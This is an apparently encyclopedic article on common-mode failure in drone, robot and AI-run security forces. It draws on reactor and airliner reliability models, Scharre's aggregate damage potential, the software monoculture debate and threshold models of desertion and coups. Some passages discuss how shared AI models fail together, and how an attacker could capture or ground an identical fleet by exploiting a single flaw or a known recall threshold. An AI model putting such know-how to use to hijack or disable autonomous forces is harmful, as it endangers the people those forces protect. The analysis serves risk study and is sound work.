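# Common-mode failure in security forces run by shared AI and software

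## What it means for a whole force to fail at once

A common-mode failure is the failure of many units at about the same time from one shared cause. The idea comes from safety engineers for nuclear reactors and airliners, who also call it common-cause failure. It has begun to matter for armies and police forces because they now buy drones, robots and AI models that come in thousands of identical copies. People generally expect a human force to fail one part at a time, as when one battalion runs out of ammunition or one precinct refuses an order while the others carry on. A force whose units all run the same model, take the same software updates or talk over the same network might instead stop, attack the wrong people or come under someone else's control within an hour.

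It is open to dispute how real this contrast is, since human armies have also collapsed very quickly. It is also open to dispute whom a sudden failure would hurt. A flaw that can switch off a dictator's drones benefits his subjects, but the same flaw in a democracy's police might leave a city unprotected. No state has a fully automated army or police force in 2026, so the evidence has to come from partly automated forces, civilian fleets of machines and laboratory tests.

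A homogeneous force here means one whose units depend on the same model, software, update channel, credentials or network. A monoculture is any group of systems so alike that one flaw or attack affects them all.

### From reactors and airliners

Engineers guard against breakdowns largely by fitting more pumps, engines or sensors than the job needs. This redundancy helps enormously if failures are independent, meaning that one unit's failure does not change the chance that another fails. If two independent pumps each fail on one day in a hundred, both will be out on one day in ten thousand. But if both pumps share a single power supply, they will go out together at least as often as the supply does. Their failures are then correlated, which means they coincide more often than independent failures would. Zio (2025), in lectures on risk assessment, warns that analysts who leave out such dependence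 will grossly underestimate the danger.

The nuclear industry was the first to address common-cause failures, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, names the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first guideline on how to model them. Aviation has its own version in the "no-single-failure requirement" for aircraft systems, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refers to in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance to airliner manufacturers.

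One of the clearest cases is Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, which left Miami for Nassau on 5 May 1983 with 172 people on board. The airliner had three engines, any one of which could keep it in the air for a while. According to the timeline in *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, a low oil pressure light came on for one engine at 09:15. The crew shut that engine down and turned back. The same light then came on for the other two, and by 09:33 both had flamed out. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine. They landed on that engine at 09:46, and nobody was hurt.

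The NTSB found that all three engines failed because mechanics had left the O-ring seals off a part in each engine's lubrication system, which let the oil leak out. The engines ran independently in flight, but three gave no more protection than one because all of them had gone through the same maintenance routine. The investigators also blamed the airline's management for not taking similar earlier incidents seriously.

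Common-mode failures usually seem to start in an office or a workshop, where somebody makes one mistake and the organisation then repeats it in every machine. Watson and Edwards (1979) studied such failures in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that errors in design and maintenance were the main causes.

### Shared causes and cascades

Many units can also fail together in a cascade, where one unit's failure causes the next to fail. Zio contrasts the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, where the failures had a shared cause, with the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which was a cascade. Components that share a load are prone to cascades because when one fails, the others have to carry more and become more likely to fail too. A cascade also occurs when one regiment runs because it has seen the neighbouring regiment run.

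One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a unit would still have failed in isolation from all the others. Each of Flight 855's engines would have failed anyway, but the frightened regiment might have stood its ground.

The same division applies to groups of AI agents, which are language models that take actions with little supervision. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that spread from agent to agent, and agents that persuade each other into a false consensus, from what it calls monoculture collapse. In monoculture collapse, agents fail on the same input because they run on the same underlying model, even if they never communicate.

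Cascades and common-mode failures need different remedies. Isolating units from one another can stop a cascade, but it does nothing about a flaw that every unit already has. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes this argument mathematically for fleets of AI agents that share a model. Dividing the fleet into segments affects how far trouble spreads between agents, but the losses that come from the shared model remain until someone prevents the harmful action outright or ends the shared dependence. The paper is about finance and its numbers are illustrative, so it supports the reasoning but gives no estimate for any real force.

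Some attacks combine cascading and common-mode failure. A computer worm spreads from machine to machine, as in a cascade, but it can do so only because each machine has the same security flaw.

### What the units of a force can share

The drones or police robots in a modern force depend on several layers of technology, and their owner may have bought a variety of products for one layer and a single product for another. "The same software" is therefore too coarse a description of what the machines have in common.

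| Shared layer | What it is | How one fault reaches every unit |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained AI model and fix how it responds | An image or phrase that fools one copy fools the others |
| Operating software | The autopilot and other code that runs the machine | A bug waits in every copy until a date or an event triggers it |
| Update channel | The servers and signing keys through which a maker sends new software | A faulty or malicious update installs itself across the force |
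| Credentials | The passwords and cryptographic keys by which units recognise a valid order | A thief with the right key can give orders to all of them |
| Satellite link | The connection for commands, video or navigation | An outage or jamming cuts off every unit that relies on it |
| Chips | The processors and radios inside | A design flaw or a hidden back door sits in the hardware, where an update may not reach it |

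Variety in one layer gives little protection against a fault in another. Drones from ten makers, running ten different AI models, would all lose contact at once if they depended on one satellite network. Ukrainian units learned this when SpaceX's Starlink went down in July 2025. Reid and colleagues point out that even models from rival companies may have the same blind spots, because they often have a similar architecture, overlapping training data and similar training methods.

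Nuclear engineers also distinguish redundant copies of a program that fail together from a single digital fault that disables many separate components (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*). A thousand drones with the same flawed autopilot are an example of the first, and a thousand drones that depend on one command server are an example of the second. Ma and colleagues would treat the server as an ordinary dependency, which an analyst can diagram in advance, and reserve the traditional term for the copies. Here, "common-mode failure" covers both, because the result is much the same for the people who rely on the force.

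### Stoppage, wrongful action and capture

A force-wide failure can take three forms. The first is a stoppage, in which drones stay on the ground, robots freeze, and dispatch systems go offline. The harm comes from whatever the force was holding back, and it largely ends when the machines restart.

Wrongful action means that units keep working but act against the wrong people or against orders. If a recognition model mistakes farm tools for rifles, every unit that runs it would make the same mistake. Having a second machine confirm the target adds little if that machine runs the same model. Reid and colleagues give the invented example of five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, which all classify a fraudulent payment as legitimate with high confidence. Wrongful action can also be impossible to undo, as when a missile has already struck. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring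 cannot substitute for prevention where harm is irreversible and nobody can step in before the act.

Captured units obey someone else. This is worse for the owner than losing them, because the other side gains every captured drone. The prospect of capture also gives an attacker a reason to prefer a homogeneous force as a target, since finding one vulnerability takes about the same work whether it exposes ten machines or ten thousand. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the danger from a deliberate attack rises with the size of the fleet when each added unit increases the attacker's gain but not the resources the attack requires.

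Whether an event counts as a failure depends on who is judging. If soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, their ruler would call it a failure, but the crowd would say the army had worked as it should.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The simplest way to quantify common-mode failure is the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers have used for decades. It assumes that a fraction of each unit's failures, called beta, comes from a cause that strikes every unit at once, and that the rest come from causes that affect only that unit.

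Suppose a force has 1,000 units, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, beta is zero and an average of 10 units are down each day. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Fewer than 20 units will be down on almost every day, so a commander can cover the losses with a small reserve. The chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

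Now let a tenth of the failures be shared, so that beta is 0.1. The steps are:

- The shared cause strikes with a daily probability of 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%, and takes down the whole force.
- Each unit also fails for reasons of its own with a daily probability of 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%.
- A single unit therefore fails on 1 − (0.999 × 0.991) = 0.999% of days, almost exactly as before.
- The chance of at least one day of total failure within a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%.

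The average number of units down is still about 10, so someone who tested the units one at a time, or read only the average in the maintenance log, could hardly tell the two forces apart. But one of them has nearly a one-in-three chance each year of a day when every unit is down.

The beta of 0.1 is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, and the result depends heavily on it. With a beta of 0.01, the yearly chance of total failure drops to about 4%, and with 0.5 it rises to 84%. Shared failures can be fairly rare in real machinery. For motor-driven pumps in US reactors, Ma and colleagues report one estimate that about 1.1% of failure events disable two pumps together.

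There are reasons to doubt that a fleet of identical drones would do so well. Pumps wear out at different rates, so failures from wear mostly happen one at a time. In the starting estimates that Ma and colleagues give, a fault inside a component, such as wear, is about half as likely as the average fault to spread to several components. A design error is 40 to 80% more likely than average to spread, and a cause in the environment, such as heat or debris, is two to three times as likely. Software does not wear out. Its flaws are design errors present in every copy from the first day, and the copies fail together if they meet the trigger together. A strange shadow on a road might confuse one drone, but a change of date or an overnight update to every machine reaches the whole fleet.

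The beta-factor model is pessimistic in another respect, since it assumes that a shared cause always takes everything. Reactor engineers have replaced it for many purposes with the alpha-factor model, which counts how many components each event actually took out. With n_k as the number of events in which exactly k components of a group failed, and n as the number of all failure events,

α_k = n_k / n

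is the share of events of that size. The US record that Ma and colleagues reproduce suggests that total failures are the minority. From 1997 to 2020 it contains 405 common-cause events, of which 69 were complete, or about one in six. The same record is also the best evidence that people can reduce the problem. There were 164 events in the five years from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020, and complete ones fell from 25 to 2. But that happened in an industry that builds slowly, under a regulator that keeps a database of these events. An army that buys drones by the ten thousand in a matter of months has neither advantage.

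Another way to express the loss of protection is the effective number of units: how many truly independent units would give the same protection as a larger, correlated group. If N is the number of units and r the average correlation between the failures of any two of them (0 for independence, 1 for units that always fail together), then

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing how much the share of a force that is down varies from day to day. This share varies less in a larger force because individual mishaps average out, but correlation limits the averaging. The effective number is the size of a force with independent failures whose share would vary just as much. For 1,000 units and r = 0.1, it is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. When failures are rare, r is close to beta, so this is essentially the force from the example above. The standard deviation in its number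 of units down is about 31, instead of the 3 it would be if units failed independently.

Buying more units does not help much. With 10,000 units and the same correlation, the effective number is still 10, because it can never exceed 1/r. Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result, that a shared model sets a minimum on a fleet's worst losses however large the fleet becomes. The remedy is to lower r, and researchers can measure whether using different models and suppliers does this.

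The effective number describes the spread of daily losses but not how bad the worst day can be. A second force of 1,000 units might have no failures on most days, but on about one day in eleven meet bad weather that gives each unit an 11% chance of failing. Like the force in the earlier example, it would lose an average of 10 units a day, with a correlation of 0.1 and an effective number of about 10. But it would practically never lose more than 150 units at once, while the earlier force loses every unit about once in three years. Anyone who quotes an effective number should therefore also say how many units could fail at once from the shared cause.

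### How alike forces are in 2026

Present forces use a fairly mixed set of airframes. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, chooses suppliers through competitions in which military operators fly the candidate drones. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the second round tested 23 platforms from 19 companies. The department plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top five companies in each of two categories, long-range strike and close combat. One company placed in both, so nine will share the order.

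An order split among nine suppliers is far from a monoculture, but its 60,000 drones would not fail independently. If the firms split the order evenly, each would deliver between 6,000 and 7,000 drones, and a defect in one firm's product could ground all of that firm's drones.

The number of suppliers is probably also a poor guide to how varied the underlying layers are. Many makers of small drones start from the same few open-source flight-control programs, such as PX4 and ArduPilot, and an army will normally connect whatever it buys to a handful of command networks. A more useful figure would be how many of the nine firms share code, radios or chips, but a list of winners doesn't show that. Economics also favours uniformity. Reid and colleagues describe agents that all run on one base model as the status quo in AI, because variety costs money and standard parts are easier to maintain and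 predict, reasoning that is also familiar in military supply.

These are also weapons that people launch, mostly to support human forces. If every drone in the American order failed tomorrow, the army would be weaker but would still exist.

### Measuring a failure

Routs, software outages and hacked fleets look different, but three measures make them easier to compare. The first is the share of the force lost, meaning the fraction of units that stopped, acted wrongly or came under someone else's control. The second is the time to lose it, from the first failure to the last, which determines whether anyone could have intervened. The third is the time to recover, which ends when the force can do its job again and may end well before every unit is back.

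Flight 855 lost all three engines within 18 minutes of the first warning light. The crew had time to turn back towards Miami but not to save the engines. Recovery took less than 13 minutes and required restarting only one engine, because the plane could land on one.

None of these figures is enough on its own. A force that loses every unit for ten minutes loses far fewer hours of service than one that loses a third of its units for a month, but it may well be worse off if an enemy chooses when those ten minutes happen.

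## The view that identical machines fail together and people do not

Someone could accept that autonomous weapons will make fewer errors than soldiers and still think an automated force more dangerous, because an error rate does not measure how many of the errors happen at once. Defenders of autonomous weapons tend to argue from error rates. They say that soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and that a machine that picks the wrong target less often would make war safer for civilians. Heller (2023) considers it only a matter of time before such weapons comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers ever have.

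Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, developed that idea into an argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He assumes that an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets on its own, works lawfully under most conditions, and asks what happens when it fails.

### From one faulty weapon to a faulty fleet

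Scharre starts with damage potential, his term for the harm a failing system could do before a human operator can correct it. It grows with the weapon's power, ammunition, range and speed of fire, and with the delay before anyone steps in. He compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars: a real missile, a real loitering munition and two hypothetical drones.

| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | Time in the air | If it mistakes friendly objects for enemy radars |
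|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile (HARM) | The operator, before launch | About 4½ minutes | One wrong hit at most, and the operator can stop firing |
| Loitering munition (Harpy) | The weapon, anywhere in a wide area | Over 2½ hours | One wrong hit per munition, but operators may be unable to recall those already flying |
| Drone that asks for approval | The operator, one radar at a time | Long enough to search a wide area | One missile may go astray before the operator halts the rest |
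| Drone that needs no approval | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | One wrong hit after another until its missiles run out |

All four could carry the same sensor and targeting software, which would give them the same chance of misreading any given object. They differ in how many objects they can examine and how many wrong strikes they can make before a person reacts.

The next step goes from the single weapon to the fleet. A software flaw in one machine probably exists in every identical machine, and so does a weakness that lets a hacker in. Scharre therefore wants armed forces to weigh the aggregate damage potential, meaning that of all the weapons of one type in operation at the same time. He gives no formula, but for identical weapons the idea amounts to

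aggregate damage potential = N × m × h

where N is the number of weapons in operation, m the number of wrong strikes each could make before someone intervenes, and h the harm from one strike. An air force with 500 of the drones that need no approval, each carrying four missiles, would have to reckon with up to 2,000 wrong strikes from a single flaw. If the drones had to ask first, m would be one at most, and lower once word of the early mistakes reached the other operators.

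Scharre thinks people do not fail together as identical machines do, because "humans tend to be idiosyncratic". Two soldiers in the same situation may come to different conclusions. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield will make exactly the same mistake.

A force with a lower error rate can therefore still carry a greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 human crews each have a one in 1,000 chance per day of attacking the wrong target, and that their errors are independent. They make one wrong attack a day on average, and more than seven on only about one day in 100,000. If 1,000 machines replace them and err half as often, but always all together because of a shared flaw, the average falls to one wrong attack every two days. However, all 1,000 machines then attack the wrong target on the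 same day about once every five and a half years, on average.

This is a bad trade if 1,000 wrong attacks in one day are worse than the same number spread over years. Scharre thinks they are, because a mass failure could kill an army's own troops all along the front or escalate a crisis into a war. By contrast, he notes that when Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the losses did not change the course of the war in Iraq.

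He also warns against trusting a low error rate, even one that testers have verified. A weapon that is safe in 99.99% of its encounters with friendly forces would still attack them hundreds of times in a campaign with millions of such encounters. This risk comes from the number of encounters, however, and would be the same for human crews with the same error rate.

### Orders that make no sense

The argument covers capture as well as accidents. Soldiers who hear "attack friendly forces" over the radio will probably take it for an enemy trick, but a machine has no wider sense of the situation to check a properly formatted order against. Scharre had made a related point about aircraft in *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, published in Defense One. A hacker might ground a modern fighter, but would struggle to fly it away with a pilot in the cockpit. To take over a remotely piloted aircraft,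 the hacker would have to replicate the controls, while changing the high-level instructions might be enough to take over an autonomous one.

His favourite example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The case supports the argument less well than it seems to, because if people's judgement varies, another officer at the same desk might have reported an attack. Variety protects a large group from all making the same error, but it does little when the decision rests with one person.

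Scharre's comparison is also narrower than one between a robot army and a human army. He compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, in which a person approves each attack, and both kinds may run identical software. He proposes keeping that person as a circuit breaker between attacks. This limits wrongful action and, if the person's own control link is sound, some kinds of capture. It does not prevent stoppage. A semi-autonomous fleet is just as exposed as an autonomous one to a bug that keeps every drone on the ground, because an operator's approval cannot get the drones flying again.

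### The monoculture warning of 2003

Computer security experts had made a similar argument more than a decade earlier. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance of personal computing had itself become a danger to society. They cited an estimate that Windows had over 97% of the market. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread so fast, they wrote, because their makers hardly had to guess what the next computer would be like.

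Geer and colleagues recommended using several kinds of machine, as a farmer plants several crops, because spare machines of the same kind would have the same vulnerabilities. They proposed that no operating system make up more than 50% of the installed base in a government or a critical industry.

They also observed that attackers need not invest in the computers they seize, since they exploit what other people have paid for. The economics are easy to make explicit. If finding a flaw costs an attacker C, and each machine that falls to it is worth v, then an attack on N identical machines pays when

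N × v > C

Suppose a flaw costs $1 million to find and each disabled drone is worth $1,000 to the attacker. A fleet of 1,000 is barely worth attacking, while a fleet of 10,000 yields $10 million for the same $1 million. If the owner splits the 10,000 into ten unrelated types, each flaw disables only 1,000 drones and the attacker again just breaks even. This would deter a criminal gang more than an enemy state, which might pay for all ten flaws if that could win it a war.

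RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that the trade group behind the report had close ties to Microsoft's main competitors. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounts that the report's lead author, Daniel Geer, lost his job at a security consultancy after the report appeared.

### The case for one well-guarded system

Critics replied that variety is expensive and that the money would buy more security if spent on guarding one system. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) asked whether any IT department could secure eight different web servers and five databases better than one of each, given the shortage of security specialists. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Microsoft's Dave Aucsmith pointed to airlines, which standardise their aircraft to save on purchase and maintenance even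 though a design defect could ground the whole fleet.

The airline comparison works for peacetime costs, but it leaves out the effects of a defect. An airline with a grounded fleet loses money while its passengers book with a rival that flies a different aircraft, but an army has no rival that will take over its war.

Schneier, one of the 2003 report's seven authors, later partly agreed with its critics. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that a single operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two in less expert hands. He added that computers with the same software differ from one another more than potatoes do. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible machines, because the rest had different settings, firewalls, antivirus programs and patches.

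This last point probably does not apply well to a military fleet. Thousands of organisations and households set up the world's office computers in their own ways, but a single army sets up its drones and has good reasons to keep them all on the same software version.

Schneier also argued that two systems are little better than one. Scott Charney of Microsoft made a similar argument when he debated Geer at a conference in 2004, saying that attackers would learn to write attacks that work on both. Charney pointed out that Slammer had caused great disruption after infecting less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet, because it clogged the network they all shared. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who described the debate in CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, voted for both speakers. He agreed with Geer that monoculture is dangerous and with Charney that its critics had no convincing remedy. Geer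 himself, in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004), conceded that moving away from monoculture was "neither cheap nor easy".

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends a monoculture combined with automated diversity, in which a computer shuffles the internal layout of each copy of a program so that an attack written for one copy fails on the next. Microsoft announced a version of this for Windows Vista in 2006. Owners keep the savings of a single product, but the shuffling protects only against attacks that depend on the layout. All the copies still respond in the same way to the same date, order or image.

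### When one system is safer than two

A simple example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a force runs on one system, and each year there is a 10% chance that someone finds a flaw and disables every unit. If the owner splits the force equally between two systems, each with its own independent 10% risk, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%. But the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%, and the average loss stays at 10% of the force. If the owner instead spends the money for a second system on hardening the first, and this halves its risk, the average loss falls to 5%, but the chance of losing everything is also 5%, compared with 1% for the split force.

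Two systems are therefore better if half the force can still do the job, as one engine out of three could keep an airliner in the air. If losing half is already a disaster, one hardened system is better. This may well be the case with capture, because the captured half can attack the other. But if hardening cut the single system's risk to below 1%, that system would be better in both cases.

How much variety helps also depends on the kind of threat. Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, cautioned that variety helps against random, independent faults, while security has to defeat an intelligent opponent. Unlike a bad update or a date bug, an enemy will deliberately target the second system too.

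Fast patching is the strongest practical argument for uniformity, because one repair can protect every machine within hours. It works well against frequent small attacks, which expose flaws while the damage is still limited, but it depends on owners installing the repair promptly. According to Geer and colleagues, a patch for the flaw Slammer used had been available for six months when it struck. They observed that operators of critical systems often delay patches because they cannot risk a faulty one, and an army in the field would have the same reason to wait. Patching also cannot fix a flaw that only the enemy knows about. Geer warned in his exchange with Aucsmith that professionals would wait for the right moment to attack, which for a hostile state would presumably be the first day of a war.

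### Newer versions of the argument

The 2025 and 2026 versions of this argument are mostly about AI agents. The "monoculture collapse" described by Reid and colleagues is essentially Scharre's replicated flaw, with a shared language model in place of shared targeting software. Nagaraj and Lee formalize the same intuition by proving that a shared model sets a minimum on a fleet's worst losses. Both strengthen the claim that identical machines fail together, but they don't affect the case for believing that people do not.

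In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another too fast for humans to intervene. Such a cascade could happen between two fleets with no code in common, so varying the software would not protect against it.

### Two assumptions

Scharre presents the independence of human errors as common sense and offers no measurements. His paper gives a reason to doubt this, since an Army investigation into the Patriot shootdowns criticised a culture among the crews of "trusting the system without question". Training and doctrine can spread a mistake between people much as an update spreads a bug, and even a mild correlation matters. By the formula for the effective number of units, 1,000 soldiers whose failures have a correlation of 0.01 give the protection of about 91 independent ones.

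A force can also collapse without its members all making "precisely the same mistake". If a thousand soldiers desert in the same week for different reasons, their commander has still lost them all. How often this happens is a historical question.

The other assumption is that machines with the same code will meet the same trigger at the same time. Eight F-22 fighters were crossing the international date line on the same deployment when their computers shut down. If they had crossed a week apart, the first failure would have been a warning to the other seven pilots. Aggregate damage potential is therefore an upper limit, and the actual damage depends on what share of the fleet meets the trigger before someone notices and stops the rest.

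## The view that human forces fail together too

Scharre expects soldiers to fail separately because they think differently. On the opposing view, they think differently but still act alike, because what is sensible for one soldier depends on what the others do. A man who stays in the line with his company has a fair chance of surviving, but if he stays while the company leaves, he will probably die for nothing. *Until the Bitter End?* (Lehmann and Zhukov, 2017) analyses surrender as a problem of this kind and quotes an American paratrooper of the Second World War: "Once the first man runs, others soon follow."

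### A hundred soldiers and one threshold

The sociologist Granovetter (1978) set out the standard model of such behaviour in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but he intended the model to cover any choice between two actions whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others choose each one. Desertion fits well, since a lone deserter is easier to catch than one of thousands.

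Suppose that 100 soldiers will each desert once a certain number of others have, and that their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The soldier with threshold 0 deserts first. His desertion is enough for the soldier with threshold 1 to follow, and those two are enough for the soldier with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have deserted.

If the soldier whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first man would still desert, but no one would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two desertions. The average threshold would rise from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference that no inspector would notice.

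Average morale can even predict the wrong outcome. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) imagines a group in which everybody would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody will go first. A company like that holds its position despite terrible morale, while the first company, with far higher thresholds on average, collapses.

Let F(x) be the share of soldiers whose threshold is x or lower, and r the share who have already gone. In the next round the share who have gone is F(r), and the desertions stop when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the number who joined rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

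The model also partly supports the idea that human forces fail piecemeal. If an army formed companies of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about half of the companies would lose one man or none, because they happened to lack a soldier with threshold 0 or 1. Friendships can also limit a cascade. When Granovetter let people give more weight to what their friends did, the crowd in which everyone had rioted usually produced only one rioter. A cascade inside one company therefore doesn't bring down an army unless other companies hear of it and draw conclusions about themselves. Lehmann and Zhukov argue that this happens, and test the idea on battles from 1939 to 2011.

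### The effect of a little randomness

Real people do not have exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko reran Granovetter's model with people who occasionally act too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3%. They set the spread of thresholds at the critical value of 12.2. With exact thresholds, almost everyone joined in for a quarter of the simulated groups of 100, and the other groups stalled. With the errors added, all the groups joined in within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 needed only 10 rounds, while groups of ten remained hard to predict.

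This weakens Granovetter's lesson about averages, at least for large forces. In a big enough group, somebody will usually act at the point where the cascade would have stopped, so the general level of discontent better predicts what happens. This is bad for commanders, because random errors in these simulations started cascades that would otherwise have failed but never stopped one that would have succeeded. Scharre relies on human idiosyncrasy to keep failures separate, but here it helped them spread. All of these results come from simulations, and neither paper measured the thresholds of real soldiers.

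### Guessing at the army's resolve

A soldier often has to decide whether to fight or leave before he has seen anyone else leave. Game theorists study such choices with a "global game", in which people want to act together but each has slightly different information. In Lehmann and Zhukov's version, the army's resolve, θ, is the largest share of its soldiers that it can lose and still fight as a unit. If everyone knew that θ was 0.4, there would be two stable outcomes. Either all the soldiers would fight or all would leave, because each expected the others to do the same.

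In practice nobody knows θ. Each soldier gets a noisy signal of it, perhaps from how the men around him look and talk, and abandons the fight if the signal falls below some cut-off. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) applies the same rule to coups, whose participants may be officers, and adds the condition that a coup starts only if the participants stand to gain from it.

The location of the cut-off depends on two quantities. Let g be what a soldier gains by having stayed if the army holds, and l what he loses by having stayed if it breaks. When the signals are very precise, the reasoning goes like this:

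- A soldier whose signal lies exactly at the cut-off cannot tell whether most of his comrades saw something better or something worse. Any share of deserters, from none to all, seems equally likely to him.
- The army breaks if that share exceeds θ, so he puts the chance of a break at 1 − θ.
- He is undecided when the expected loss from staying equals the expected gain, which means (1 − θ) × l = θ × g.
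- The army therefore breaks if θ is below l / (g + l).

With g at 3 and l at 1, an army breaks if it cannot spare a quarter of its men. Suppose the enemy then begins to treat prisoners well, so that a soldier has more to lose by fighting on in a broken army, and l rises to 3. The dividing line moves to one half. An army that could spare 40% of its men would hold in the first case and dissolve in the second, although nothing had changed in its own ranks. (Lehmann and Zhukov's appendix prints the complement of this fraction. That would make armies steadier as surrender became more attractive, so it is probably a slip.)

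The errors in the soldiers' signals are independent in this model, so each man misjudges the situation in his own way, as Scharre says. Yet nearly all of them fight or nearly all of them leave. Their failures are correlated because each has a reason to do what he thinks the others will do.

### Coups and the belief in a winner

Military coups are a hard test of this theory because officers must pick a side within hours and may die if they choose wrong. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that officers join the side they expect other officers to join, which makes a coup unlike a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) reports that most of the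 officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

Plotters therefore try to persuade the army that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined the coup. This tactic explains why plotters head for the radio station, and why coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, whose claims to control the army are harder to believe.

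In August 1991, the leaders of the Soviet coup had far more force than their opponent, Boris Yeltsin. According to Singh, Yeltsin's side spread the false impression that officers and soldiers were abandoning the coup leaders in large numbers. The coup leaders came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament.

Soldiers may well see through a false order to attack their own side, as Scharre expects. But a false report that everyone else has changed sides seems much harder to resist, because sensible officers will change sides too if they believe it.

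Critics accept the mechanism more readily than Singh's claim that little else matters. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that ideology decided what officers found believable in Germany in 1944 and Japan in 1936. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana where the plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized the state broadcaster and still lost. Singh answered in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that they had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, which convinced nobody. He may be right, but his theory is hard to refute if it can explain any failed broadcast as a poor one.

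### Discontent that nobody can see

A government that watches for signs of disloyalty may see none before a collapse. The economist Timur Kuran explains why in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). In his model, a person who dislikes the regime weighs the rewards and punishments for his public stance against the discomfort of hiding what he thinks. He hides it while the opposition looks weak. As the opposition appears to grow, speaking out becomes the better choice, first for the people who hate the regime most and then for the others. Each person who speaks out makes it easier for the next, so a small shock can expose discontent that already existed.

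Kuran's examples include the Russian Revolution of February 1917. People widely believed the army was loyal to the Tsar, and three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders, "but nothing serious". In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure, 16 months before he fled.

The theory concerns whole societies, and Kuran's definition of a revolution excludes coups. But it should apply at least as well inside an army, where open dissent is a crime. In Granovetter's model, a soldier with a threshold of 5 and one with a threshold of 95 both salute, and neither has much reason to reveal his threshold to his commander. Flaws in software can also stay hidden for years. But an engineer who finds a flaw in one machine has found it in every copy, while a commander who discovers one disloyal soldier has learned little about the rest.

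### Whether machines would be steadier

If human forces collapse because soldiers are afraid and watch one another, machines might hold out better. A drone feels no fear, and it does not turn back just because the drone beside it has. This claim is untested, but the threshold model shows how it could be true.

Granovetter assigns a threshold of 100% to people who would never join, and a drone that ignores its neighbours has the same threshold. If a drone replaces the soldier with threshold 50 in the first example, the 50 men with thresholds from 0 to 49 desert, but the next man needs to see 51 deserters, so the other half of the force stays. Given what Macy and Evtushenko found about small errors, one such gap would probably not stop desertion from spreading through a large force, but many might.

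The advantage shrinks once machines respond to one another, as they must to work as a group. For example, 1,000 identical drones might each be programmed to return to base once 300 have dropped out, a sensible precaution against wasting a beaten force. Losing 299 drones would change nothing, but losing one more would make the other 700 leave at once. An enemy who learned the number could therefore remove all 1,000 by destroying 300. People's thresholds for leaving vary, so a collapse in a human force has some chance of stopping partway.

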